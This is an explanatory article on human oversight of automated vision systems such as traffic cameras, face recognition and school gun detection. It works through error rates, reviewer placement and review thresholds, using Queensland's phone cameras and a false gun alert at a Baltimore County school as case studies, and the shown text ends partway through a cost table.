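# Human Oversight of Automated Vision Systems in Use

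## How a vision system raises an alert and what a human overseer is for

Human oversight of automated vision systems means having people check, correct or stop software that interprets images. A vision system turns data from a camera, scanner or similar sensor into detections, matches or classifications that people or machines then act on. Police forces use these systems to match faces against lists of wanted people, road authorities use them to find drivers holding phones, hospitals use them to mark possible disease on scans, and carmakers use them to steer cars. An error can lead to a wrongful fine or arrest, a late diagnosis or a death. Most operators rely on a person to catch errors, and European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. How much the overseer can catch depends on what the software passes on and what it discards, how often it is wrong, and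 what the overseer can do about an error.

### From the camera to the record

Roadside cameras in Queensland, Australia, take several images of every passing vehicle, covering the number plate and the front seats, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Software checks the images for a driver using a phone or anyone in the front without a seatbelt. If it finds neither, it deletes the images. If it finds a possible offence, it sends the image to the Queensland Revenue Office, where an authorised officer decides whether anyone broke the law.

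The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one more stage, in which staff at the private company that runs the cameras review each suspected offence before the revenue office does. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments, from nine portable cameras and twelve fixed lanes (one photograph can count more than once, because the software may assess it for both phones and seatbelts). It discarded 98.7% of them and left 2.7 million for the company's reviewers. About 114,000 fines followed, according to an audit figure reported in iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, or roughly four for every hundred assessments that reached the company's reviewers. The company was deliberately reviewing a large number of assessments while it improved the system's accuracy, so the other ninety-six were not all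 software errors.

Other vision systems differ mainly in how they turn pixels into a score. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the steps for faces in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). Software finds the face in the picture, aligns it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers representing that face. It then compares the template with another, from a passport photo or a police database, and produces a similarity score. A phone or tumour detector needs no second picture. Its score measures how strongly the image resembles the phones or tumours in its training data.

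The system raises an alert, reporting that it has found what it was set to look for, only when the score is above a threshold. Grother stresses that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. The first human decision about an image is therefore made before the image is taken. His example is a database search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. In what he calls an investigation, the threshold is zero and a person reviews all eight. If each individual appears in the database once, at least seven of those faces belong to the wrong person. With a threshold of 3.0, only the top candidate remains, and the runner-up, at 2.998, is excluded by 0.002. In a "lights out" mode, the system treats its result as correct and nobody reviews it.

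Errors can arise well before the system applies its threshold. Face recognition works within limits of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution, and outside them its scores can be too high or too low. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel image that produced a high score against a picture of somebody else. A reviewer who sees the score without the original image cannot detect such an error.

An alert is followed by a human decision, an action (such as a fine, a police stop, a biopsy or braking) and a record. The record is easy to neglect, but to learn later how well the process worked, an operator needs the image, the score, the reviewer's decision and, if it ever becomes known, the correct answer. Queensland deletes unflagged images, which protects drivers' privacy but prevents anyone from later counting the offences the software missed, unless the operator sets some images aside first.

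### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe the reviewer in such a sequence as either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must decide before anything happens, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. Writers use both phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, proposed defining them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch.

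Having a person in the loop differs in practice from having one on the loop when that person does nothing. If an officer in the loop falls ill, fines go unissued, whereas if a safety driver on the loop looks away, the car keeps driving. An older and influential ten-level scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the scale presents a difference in kind as just one more increment. They seem right about this, because when the reviewer is tired, absent or overloaded, the first arrangement fails by not acting and the second by acting unchecked.

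One person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others at the same time. In an example from the same paper, a car prompts the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. It picks its own route unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, but somebody may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a third, anticipatory way of being on the loop, alongside watching live and reviewing logs afterwards. Only live supervision can change a decision as it is being made, since log reviews and advance settings affect later ones.

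By these definitions, the Queensland officer is in the loop for every fine. The transport department, which holds the camera company to accuracy targets, is on the loop at a distance. Nobody is in either position for an individual image that the software discards. The phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide this gap, because a system can have a person review every alert without anyone reviewing what it misses.

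A reviewer whose approval is required may still not be able to correct errors. Someone who must click "approve" on each case, and approves them all, is in the loop by definition, but the outcomes are the same as a fully automatic system's, only delayed. This is nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but does not change outcomes when the machine is wrong. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, arguing that anyone the process needs in order to run is part of it and lacks the distance to supervise it. This is stricter than ordinary usage and often impractical, because the person who must confirm a face match is usually the only one who can spot an error before officers act on it. Baum and Laux acknowledge this problem and suggest that when one person has to be both part of the process and its overseer, someone independent should review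 the overall pattern of decisions.

### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

Whether a reviewer improves anything can be measured by counting four outcomes. A hit is an alert when the target (a phone, a tumour, a wanted face) is present in the image. A false alarm, called a false match in face recognition, is an alert when the target is absent. A miss is no alert when the target is present, and a correct rejection is no alert when it is absent. The same four outcomes apply when people judge images, so a reviewer who dismisses a real target has also committed a miss.

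The hit rate is the share of real targets that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of target-free images that raise one. Vendors and test laboratories tend to report these two rates, but a reviewer cannot use them alone to judge how likely the next alert is to be correct. The reviewer also needs to know the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all images that contain the target.

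Take a million images, of which 100 contain a real target. The system detects 90% of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It finds 90 of the 100 and misses ten. Of the 999,900 other images it flags one in a thousand, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. The reviewer receives 1,090 alerts, 90 of them correct, so precision is about 8%. In general,

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

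The same software's precision changes with how common targets are. If 10,000 of the million images contained a target instead of 100, the system would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 990 false ones, for a precision of 90%. This is why a system that did well in a trial with many targets can overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms when it is used on ordinary traffic or a healthy population, where targets are rare.

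An operator unhappy with 8% can raise the threshold, at the price of more misses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a faint signal out of noise, describes the exchange. Every image yields some amount of evidence that the target is there. Images with a target yield more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the observer, human or machine, has to pick a level of evidence at which to say yes. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, the theory separates two things that a plain score for accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two groups, and it measures how well the observer tells targets from non-targets:

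d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. An observer who says yes equally often to targets and non-targets has a d′ of zero.

An observer also has a response bias, a general tendency to say yes or no. It is usually measured as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], the formula in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. A positive c means a bias towards no. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives an example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 40%, with z values of 0.842 and −0.253, so d′ is 1.095. Using the same z values, c is about −0.29, a mild bias towards yes.

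The system in the million-image example has a d′ of about 4.4, four times as high, and eleven out of twelve of its alerts are still wrong. High sensitivity does not rescue precision when targets are this rare. Holding d′ at that level and moving only the threshold gives the following, if both groups of images follow bell curves of equal width:

| Targets detected | Targets missed | False alarms | Precision |
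|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 5 | about 3,200 | 3% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 80 of 100 | 20 | about 210 | 28% |

Accepting ten extra misses avoids nearly 800 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which no formula can determine.

A human reviewer who sees only the system's alerts can remove false alarms but cannot recover targets the system missed. Suppose the reviewer rejects 95% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones. About 50 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, along with 81 of the 90 real targets, so precision rises from 8% to 62%. However, the reviewer has wrongly rejected nine real targets, in addition to the ten the system missed.

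The same measures apply to a human overseer, who has to detect the machine's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe overseers by their sensitivity, which is how well they detect the system's errors, and their leaning, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer detects. It needs separate figures for false alarms and misses, since the reviewer above catches 95% of the false alarms and none of the misses. A plain count of correct decisions would be misleading here, because someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 92% of the time and find no targets.

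*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the reviewer's job as telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In this model, how readily a reviewer should accept the machine's advice depends on which of them is more accurate. When they are about equally accurate, the reviewer does best with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice. A bias towards acceptance helps when the machine is more accurate, but can hurt when the reviewer is. A general instruction to "be sceptical" or "trust the system" is therefore a guess until someone has measured the accuracy of both.

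### What the overseer has to achieve

These measures can be used to test whether oversight is meaningful, which it is if the person improves outcomes in the cases where the machine is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when human involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality, and effective when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. The reviewer in the example passes this test for false alarms, because 950 people escape a wrong accusation, but fails it for misses.

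An operator also has to count the correct outputs that the reviewer overturned. If the system detects drivers using their phones, losing nine offences to spare 950 drivers looks like a good exchange. But a hospital might well prefer to have the second reader do something else if the review dismissed nine cancers while preventing 950 unnecessary recalls.

A broader definition came out of a week-long seminar in summer 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers tried to agree on what human oversight of AI is. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), briefly defines it as a human activity of monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues,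 2026) gives the full working definition, which adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns and trains people for it; that it is often spread over several people and supported by technology; and that those people intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective when it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe.

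Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition within that definition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice a bad output while the system carries on as normal. In synergy, people overrule the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. Many descriptions of human review imply synergy, but the conditions they set out support handover at best.

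They also separate the task from its oversight. In their example, the task is to read a head scan and decide on treatment. A radiologist or emergency doctor does this with software that marks suspected bleeding and gives a probability. A senior radiologist oversees the task by auditing those decisions, and a safety officer does so by watching for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. The doctor who reads the scan may do both jobs, by correcting one output and then reporting that the same fault keeps coming back.

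In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions and hold that a human overseer is effective only if all four are met.

The overseer needs the power to intervene, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A broken stop button does not provide this power, and neither does a chance to object in a workplace that routinely ignores objections. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. A real option can also become a pseudo-option if the overseer has only a fraction of a second to override the system.

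The next condition is epistemic access, which means that the overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is sufficient for the job. For example, a name and a score are not enough to check a face match, but two clear photographs may be.

They use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion destroys self-control, and the job itself can too. In their example, a person supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, and the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, so it would be odd to blame the individual.

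Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone else involved. Some overseers may lack these intentions out of malice, but indifference and conflicts of interest are probably more common causes. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Motivation also depends on how the work feels. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

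The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying that it works. Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a university admissions tool. An organisation could check off all four conditions and still have reviewers who catch only a third of the errors, which it would discover only by counting outcomes.

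Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or the absence of an alert without weighing contrary evidence, weakens three of the four conditions, all except the power to intervene. Experiments have found it in experienced radiologists as well as novices. According to Sterz and colleagues, it is most likely with systems that work well, since it is rational to focus on other things when the machine is nearly always right. In the million-image example, a reviewer who trusts the system to flag every target leaves 998,910 images unopened, ten of which contain a target.

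## Choosing where in the process people review

A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot find the ten missed targets in the million-image example, however carefully they work, but someone at another point in the process might. An operator can have people check inputs before a search, confirm alerts before anyone acts, answer the system's requests for help, judge the same images independently, watch the system with the power to stop it, or audit its results afterwards. People in each position can catch different errors, so many operators need reviewers in more than one.

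### Six positions for a reviewer

An input check happens before the software produces any result. A person looks at a search photo, or at a camera's position and settings, and refuses whatever the software cannot handle. Such a check could have kept out the 32-by-24-pixel face that scored highly against a stranger. It can also stop a search that has no lawful purpose, but it cannot reveal mistakes the software makes with good pictures. It typically adds a minute or so per search, before there is any alert to respond to or any software result that could sway the reviewer. This suits a detective submitting a single photograph. Nobody can inspect every image a roadside camera takes, so people can check only the camera's position and settings. Rachel Vagg, Queensland's Auditor-General, told a committee that it is important to check both what goes into a system and what comes out (Queensland Parliament,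 *Public Briefing*, 2025).

People usually take "human in the loop" to mean that a reviewer confirms each alert before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can catch a false alarm if the image shows evidence against it, but not an error that depends on facts outside the image. They also cannot catch a miss, because the system produces no alert for them to review. Confirmation delays action by the time an alert spends in the queue plus the time someone takes to look at it. A few days make little difference to a traffic fine, but a minute can matter a great deal when the alert is for a gun. Confirmation suits actions that are hard to undo, provided there are few enough alerts for people to examine each one properly.

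A system can also refer only the cases it is uncertain about to a person. In one common design, the software dismisses images that score below a lower threshold, acts on those above an upper one, and refers the rest. This saves a lot of labour, and only the referred cases wait. However, people don't get to review errors the software makes with high confidence. If it gives a snack packet a very high score as a gun, it acts without referring the image to anyone. The system also needs a safe way to wait for an answer. A fine can sit in a queue, but a car that is uncertain about an obstruction has to slow down or stop before a remote helper can be of use. This approach suits large volumes, as long as the operator has checked that the software's high-confidence answers are more accurate than its low-confidence ones.

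Having a person judge the same images without seeing the software's output gives the fullest protection against misses before anyone acts. Suppose that person reads all million images and finds 80 of the 100 targets. If the person and the software make mistakes independently, the person finds eight of the ten targets that the software missed, and together they find 98. The real total will usually be lower because both tend to miss blurred or half-hidden targets. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, which takes more time. The main drawback, though, is that the person reads a million images instead of 1,090 alerts. This is practical for some hospital scans, which a doctor would read anyway, but not for a road authority's images.

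A person who watches the system and can stop it adds no delay, because the system acts without waiting for approval. The watcher can catch errors that unfold slowly and visibly, such as a car drifting towards the edge of its lane, but not errors that are over before they can react. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 56 metres in two seconds, so a driver who needs two seconds to notice a hazard and brake cannot respond in time to one 40 metres ahead. This arrangement suits actions that a person can halt partway and situations in which waiting for approval would be dangerous.

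An audit afterwards comes too late for the first people an error affects, but it can find faults that nobody would notice in a single case. In Queensland, some drivers wrongly received double demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences that cameras captured between November 2021 and August 2023, as reported in GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program*. By the time an analysis of issued offences uncovered the fault, a few people's licences had been wrongly suspended. Officers could have judged every photograph correctly and still missed the fault, because it lay in the penalty. An audit can also find cases the system missed, but only if the operator has kept some of the images that raised no alert.

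| Position | Reversibility of the action | Time available | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking inputs | Useful before any search, especially one that could lead to an arrest | Minutes before the search | Low, unless people check only the equipment |
| Confirming alerts | Best when the action is hard to undo | Long enough to examine each alert | Any number of images, but a manageable number of alerts |
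| Answering requests for help | Either, if the system can wait safely | As long as the system can safely wait | High, with few referrals |
| Judging independently in parallel | Best when both misses and wrong actions do lasting harm | Hours or days | Low, because people read every case |
| Watching with the power to stop | The person must be able to halt or reverse the action partway | Longer than the watcher's reaction time | A few live feeds per person |
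| Auditing afterwards | Sufficient alone only if the operator can undo or compensate for errors | Days to months | Any, through sampling |

The first consideration is whether an operator can fully undo an error. If so, it can act on alerts immediately and audit them later. Otherwise, someone should confirm each alert before the operator acts, provided there is time. How many cases people can review also depends on volume and staffing. Reviewing alerts does not catch misses, so people also need to either judge the images in parallel with the software or conduct an audit that includes images it dismissed.

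### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

In Queensland, three people must confirm an alert before it can lead to a fine. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), by the privacy consultancy IIS Partners, describes the process. When software inside the camera finds a possible offence, it makes a close-up in which nobody can identify the vehicle, and the contractor's reviewers examine it. The cases they confirm go to a government officer for a decision, which another officer checks. The two officers work in sequence, so they do not provide the independent parallel judgement described above.

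The Queensland Audit Office published the number of cases at each stage in 2024. Subtraction gives a rough count of how many went no further:

| Stage | Received | Passed on | Went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 205.7 million (98.7%) |
| Contractor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | about 2.56 million (95%) |
| Revenue office, two officers per case | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | about 23,000 (17%) |

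The last column is approximate because the units change. The software and the contractor's reviewers handle assessments, while the revenue office handles potential offences. The fines include some that the office later withdrew. Of every hundred assessments that reached a person, about five went on to the revenue office and about four became fines.

The contractor's reviewers do nearly all the human filtering. They rejected more than a hundred cases for every one that dropped out at the revenue office. When they see no offence, the contractor deletes the image, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). The state therefore cannot detect a careless rejection at this stage, just as it cannot detect an offence the software missed.

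About one in six cases that the contractor passed on did not end in a fine. This suggests that the officers do not simply approve every case, although some cases are dropped for reasons other than disagreement about the picture. The figure does not measure how often the officers are right. In 2022 IIS Partners recommended a long-term analysis of the accuracy of the officers who make the final check. By its 2024 assessment, the revenue office had quality checks in place but nobody had done that analysis.

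Some errors get past all three reviewers. A Brisbane driver received a A$1,161 fine and four demerit points for having a phone on his lap, although both photographs on the notice showed it in a windscreen mount, according to CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*. One case can't establish how common such errors are.

Other errors are impossible for a reviewer to catch from the photograph alone. At the Queensland Parliament briefing, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who had long carried a doctor's letter excusing them from wearing a seatbelt. A police officer at the roadside could read the letter, but a camera cannot, and the constituents found that it was no longer enough and they now had to complete a form. A photograph may also correctly show an offence by someone who had stolen the car. Only the owner can supply that information,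 so the process needs a way for people to reply after the notice arrives.

But those replies are a poor measure of accuracy. A similar scheme's reported error rate in New South Wales fell from 4% to under 1%, according to a 2022 assessment by the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads. That rate counts only errors that drivers reported or successfully challenged, so a wrongful fine counts as correct if the driver pays it to avoid the trouble of disputing it. According to an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Queensland's seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, Queensland's notices in effect offer a choice between paying and going to court, and prosecutors dropped contested seatbelt cases at the last minute. If so, the courts could not rule on the evidence in those cases.

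Adding reviewers in sequence reduces wrongful fines but increases missed offences. Suppose each of three reviewers lets through 10% of false alarms and 95% of real offences, can only reject cases, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Together they let through one false alarm in a thousand, but only 86% of real offences. This trade-off would be bad for cancer screening but is sensible for traffic fines, because a wrongful fine harms an innocent person and most unpunished offences do not lead to a crash.

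### The images nobody reviews

The images the software discards are the largest group in the table, and in the routine process the system deletes them without anyone looking at them. The transport department compares the software's results with human assessments in weekly audits, but the Queensland Audit Office does not say whether these audits include discarded images. If the audits do not, the department has no direct way to learn how many offences the software misses.

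In February 2025, Michael Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked for the false positive and false negative rates (the rates of false alarms and misses) from the seatbelt system's accuracy tests. The transport minister gave neither in his answer to Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025) and referred Berkman to the Treasurer, whose portfolio includes the revenue office. Berkman asked the Treasurer in April.

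The missing information also affects how the software improves. Its developers train it partly on the human reviewers' yes-or-no decisions, according to the 2022 privacy assessment. Reviewers judge only the images the software has flagged, so it can learn from its false alarms but not from the offences it failed to flag. Over time, this could make the software less likely to flag images and the reviewers' figures look better, while the number of missed offences rose.

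Lowering the threshold helps somewhat, because reviewers then see more of the images the software rated doubtful, but they still don't see any images below the new threshold.

Reviewing a random sample of discards would provide an estimate of missed offences. Suppose the department set aside 10,000 of the 205.7 million and reviewers found five offences. That would imply about 103,000 missed offences in the year, nearly as many as the fines. The estimate would be imprecise because the sample contained so few offences, and its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 33,000 to 240,000. Finding none would still be compatible with as many as 62,000 misses. To lower that limit to about 2,000, reviewers would have to examine 300,000 discards without finding an offence, which would add 11% to the contractor's workload. A sample of 10,000 would add less than half a per cent and would be enough to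 show whether misses were a serious problem.

The main argument against this sampling is privacy. Almost everyone in the sample would have done nothing wrong, and the state's regulations provide for deleting images that show no offence. This is a serious objection, but the system already produces cropped images that hide the vehicle's identity. Reviewers could examine a small sample of these and delete them soon afterwards, if the regulations allow it.

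The Queensland Audit Office criticised how the transport department managed AI risks. Queensland has required its departments to assess the ethical risks of their AI systems since September 2024. A year later, the transport department had not completed a full assessment of the cameras, so it did not know whether it had identified and managed all the risks. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used and no department-wide arrangements for overseeing them. The audit office did credit the camera programme with an oversight board, clear responsibilities and human review. It did not judge whether the system itself was ethical, and it did not recommend measuring misses.

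Sally Stannard, the department's director-general, accepted the recommendations and pointed out that the cameras were in use before the policy existed. In its reply to the Queensland Audit Office, the department promised an ethical risk assessment of the cameras by 31 December 2025 and the wider changes by early 2027. The assessment could lead the department to sample its discards, but only if someone raises the issue.

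### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Queensland's process at least ensures that reviewers finish before anyone receives a fine. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came even though reviewers had correctly cancelled a false alarm within two minutes.

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches video from existing security cameras for guns. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police if they validate it. Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

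At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert. By 7:06 the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a member of the county police department who worked with schools had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23.

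Police found Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he described about eight police cars and officers who pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The software's vendor blamed the alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The vendor called the alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025).

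The inspector general's investigation, which The Baltimore Banner reported, describes how the principal missed the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss a cancellation message. The principal then tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

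The warning also lost information as it passed from person to person. The officers who arrived had good reason to prepare for a weapon, because they were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". That description did not mention that the report had started with software, or that three people had already looked at the image and rejected it.

If an alert goes to responders and verifiers at the same time, responders can act before anyone has verified it. On the official route, safety staff had to validate the alert before the police could be called. But the principal received the alert at the same time as the safety staff and could also call the police. The staff could not stop the principal from doing so. They could only send a correction, which might not be read in time.

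Even rare failures of this kind matter when most alerts are false. The school system had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If 100 of 10,000 alerts justified a call, and recipients mistakenly called the police for 1% of the other 9,900, the police would receive 100 justified calls and 99 unjustified ones.

Telling everyone immediately could save lives if a gunman is in the building, especially since the verifier might be away from their desk. At Kenwood, however, verification took no more than about two minutes, and eleven more passed before the principal contacted the officer. An operator worried about an absent verifier can send the alert to a backup after a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds. The operator can then release it to responders, marked as unverified, only if the backup does not answer either. A cancellation should also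 replace the original alert on every screen, so that nobody can open the alert without seeing that it was cancelled.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The school system first responded with retraining and reminders that administrators should take concerns to its safety or school directors, and later agreed to adopt the recommendations. Sending unverified alerts to fewer people is likely to help most. Retraining depends on every recipient remembering the procedure while looking at what may be a picture of a student with a gun, and the investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place because the school system supplied no attendance records. Before calling the precinct, the school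 resource officer could also ask whether the safety staff had validated the alert.

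## Deciding which cases reach a person and how many reviewers are needed

The Kenwood alert went to more people than it should have. Most operators have the opposite problem, because their systems process far more images than staff can look at. They need a rule for choosing which images to review and enough people to review them. The choice of rule and the number of reviewers both depend on how much a review improves the outcome.

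### What a review stage adds

When reviewers confirm alerts, two figures describe their work: their catch rate for false alarms, and their acceptance rate, which is the share of the machine's correct alerts that they confirm. Then

surviving false alarms = machine's false alarms × (1 − catch rate)

surviving true alerts = machine's true alerts × acceptance rate

Dividing the second line by the first shows how review changes the odds that an alert is correct:

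odds after review = odds before review × acceptance rate ÷ (1 − catch rate)

The odds before review are 90 to 1,000 and the multiplier is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the odds after review are 1.62 to 1, a precision of 62%. A reviewer who approves everything has a multiplier of 1, and so does one who rejects half of all alerts at random, even though their log would record many disagreements with the machine. For the same reason, the 95% rejection rate of the contractor's reviewers in Queensland does not by itself show how well they tell offences from false alarms.

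Doctors use the same arithmetic when they follow a cheap test with an expensive one. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, gives an example in which the first test detects 95% of infections and the second detects 80%. Together they detect 76% (0.95 × 0.80), and a healthy person is misdiagnosed only if both tests err. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the two tests make their mistakes independently.

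### Cases that are hard for both

Multiplying average error rates can badly underestimate how often two checks make the same mistake. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who took the same stool test twice. The first round gave 129 false positives and the second gave 111 (8.5% of patients). If the errors were independent, about 11 of the first 129 patients would have had a second false positive, but 63 did. Repeating one test is an extreme case, because whatever caused the first error is probably still present.

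A person and a piece of software differ more than that, but they may still find the same images hard. Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects 98% of easy target-free images and 60% of hard ones, such as a dark wallet held like a phone. On a test set where 8% of these images are hard, the reviewer correctly rejects 95% of them. The software raises false alarms mostly on things that look like phones. If 40% of its false alarms are hard, the reviewer rejects 83% of them, so 172 of the 1,000 false alarms get through review instead of the 50 expected from the test set. Precision after review is then 32% instead of 62%.

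Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into a formula for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If the person and the software look for a cancer separately,

chance that both miss it = average human miss rate × average machine miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cancers that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. Strigini and colleagues also worked through an example in which readers see the software's marks. In it, 80% of cancers are easy and 20% are difficult, and the software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. The readers miss 23.5% of all cancers but about 61% of those the software missed. As a result, 8.4% of all cancers are missed by both, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give 3.2%. Even within the difficult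 group, the readers do much worse when the software has failed. They may be relying on its marks, or the group may still mix easier cases with harder ones. Strigini and colleagues note that ordinary trial data may not distinguish these explanations.

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary images leaves a wide range of possible catch rates for the software's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies language models checking one another, uses a classical result in probability that shows why. Two checkers cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong alone, and they are both wrong less often than the product of their error rates only if their errors tend to fall on different cases. In the million-image example, the software wrongly flags 0.1% of target-free images, and a reviewer who judges 95% of target-free images correctly misjudges the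 other 5%. That 5% could include all of the software's false alarms, in which case the reviewer would catch none of them.

Some evidence suggests that people and vision software differ usefully in the mistakes they make. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers made similar mistakes to one another, even when their designs and training labels differed, while people's mistakes were less similar to the classifiers'. This favours having a person check the software's output rather than a second program. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* was a small pilot with 30 cases. The software did poorly on seven and most radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would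 be about 1.4 cases, so the result is consistent with independence, but 30 cases are too few to establish it.

An operator has to measure how often reviewers catch the machine's errors, and cannot assume that they catch all of them or none. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this for face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They found that stricter thresholds leave fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are harder to catch. An operator who changes the threshold therefore needs to measure the catch rate again.

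### Setting thresholds by cost

The simplest way to route cases is a single threshold, with a person reviewing everything above it. With two thresholds, people review only the cases between them. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), social media companies commonly take a similar approach, using software to estimate how harmful a post is and fixed thresholds to decide whether to remove it and whether to send it to a moderator. Some breast screening programmes use a risk score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

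Where to put the thresholds is a question of cost. A case should go to a person if

expected cost of the best automatic action > cost of the review + expected cost of the reviewer's own errors

In an invented example for a phone camera, a missed offence costs society $40, a wrongful fine costs $400 and a review costs $2. The reviewer again confirms 90% of real offences and rejects 95% of false alarms. If the chance of an offence is p, the average cost in dollars is 40p for dismissing the image, 400(1 − p) for fining automatically, and 2 + 0.10 × 40p + 0.05 × 400(1 − p) = 22 − 16p for review.

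| Chance of an offence | Dismiss | Fine automatically | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.00 | $320.00 | $18.80 | Dismiss |
| 60% | $24.00 | $160.00 | $12.40 | Review |
| 95% | $38.00 | $20.00 | $6.80 | Review |
| 99% | $39.60 | $4.00 | $6.16 | Fine automatically |

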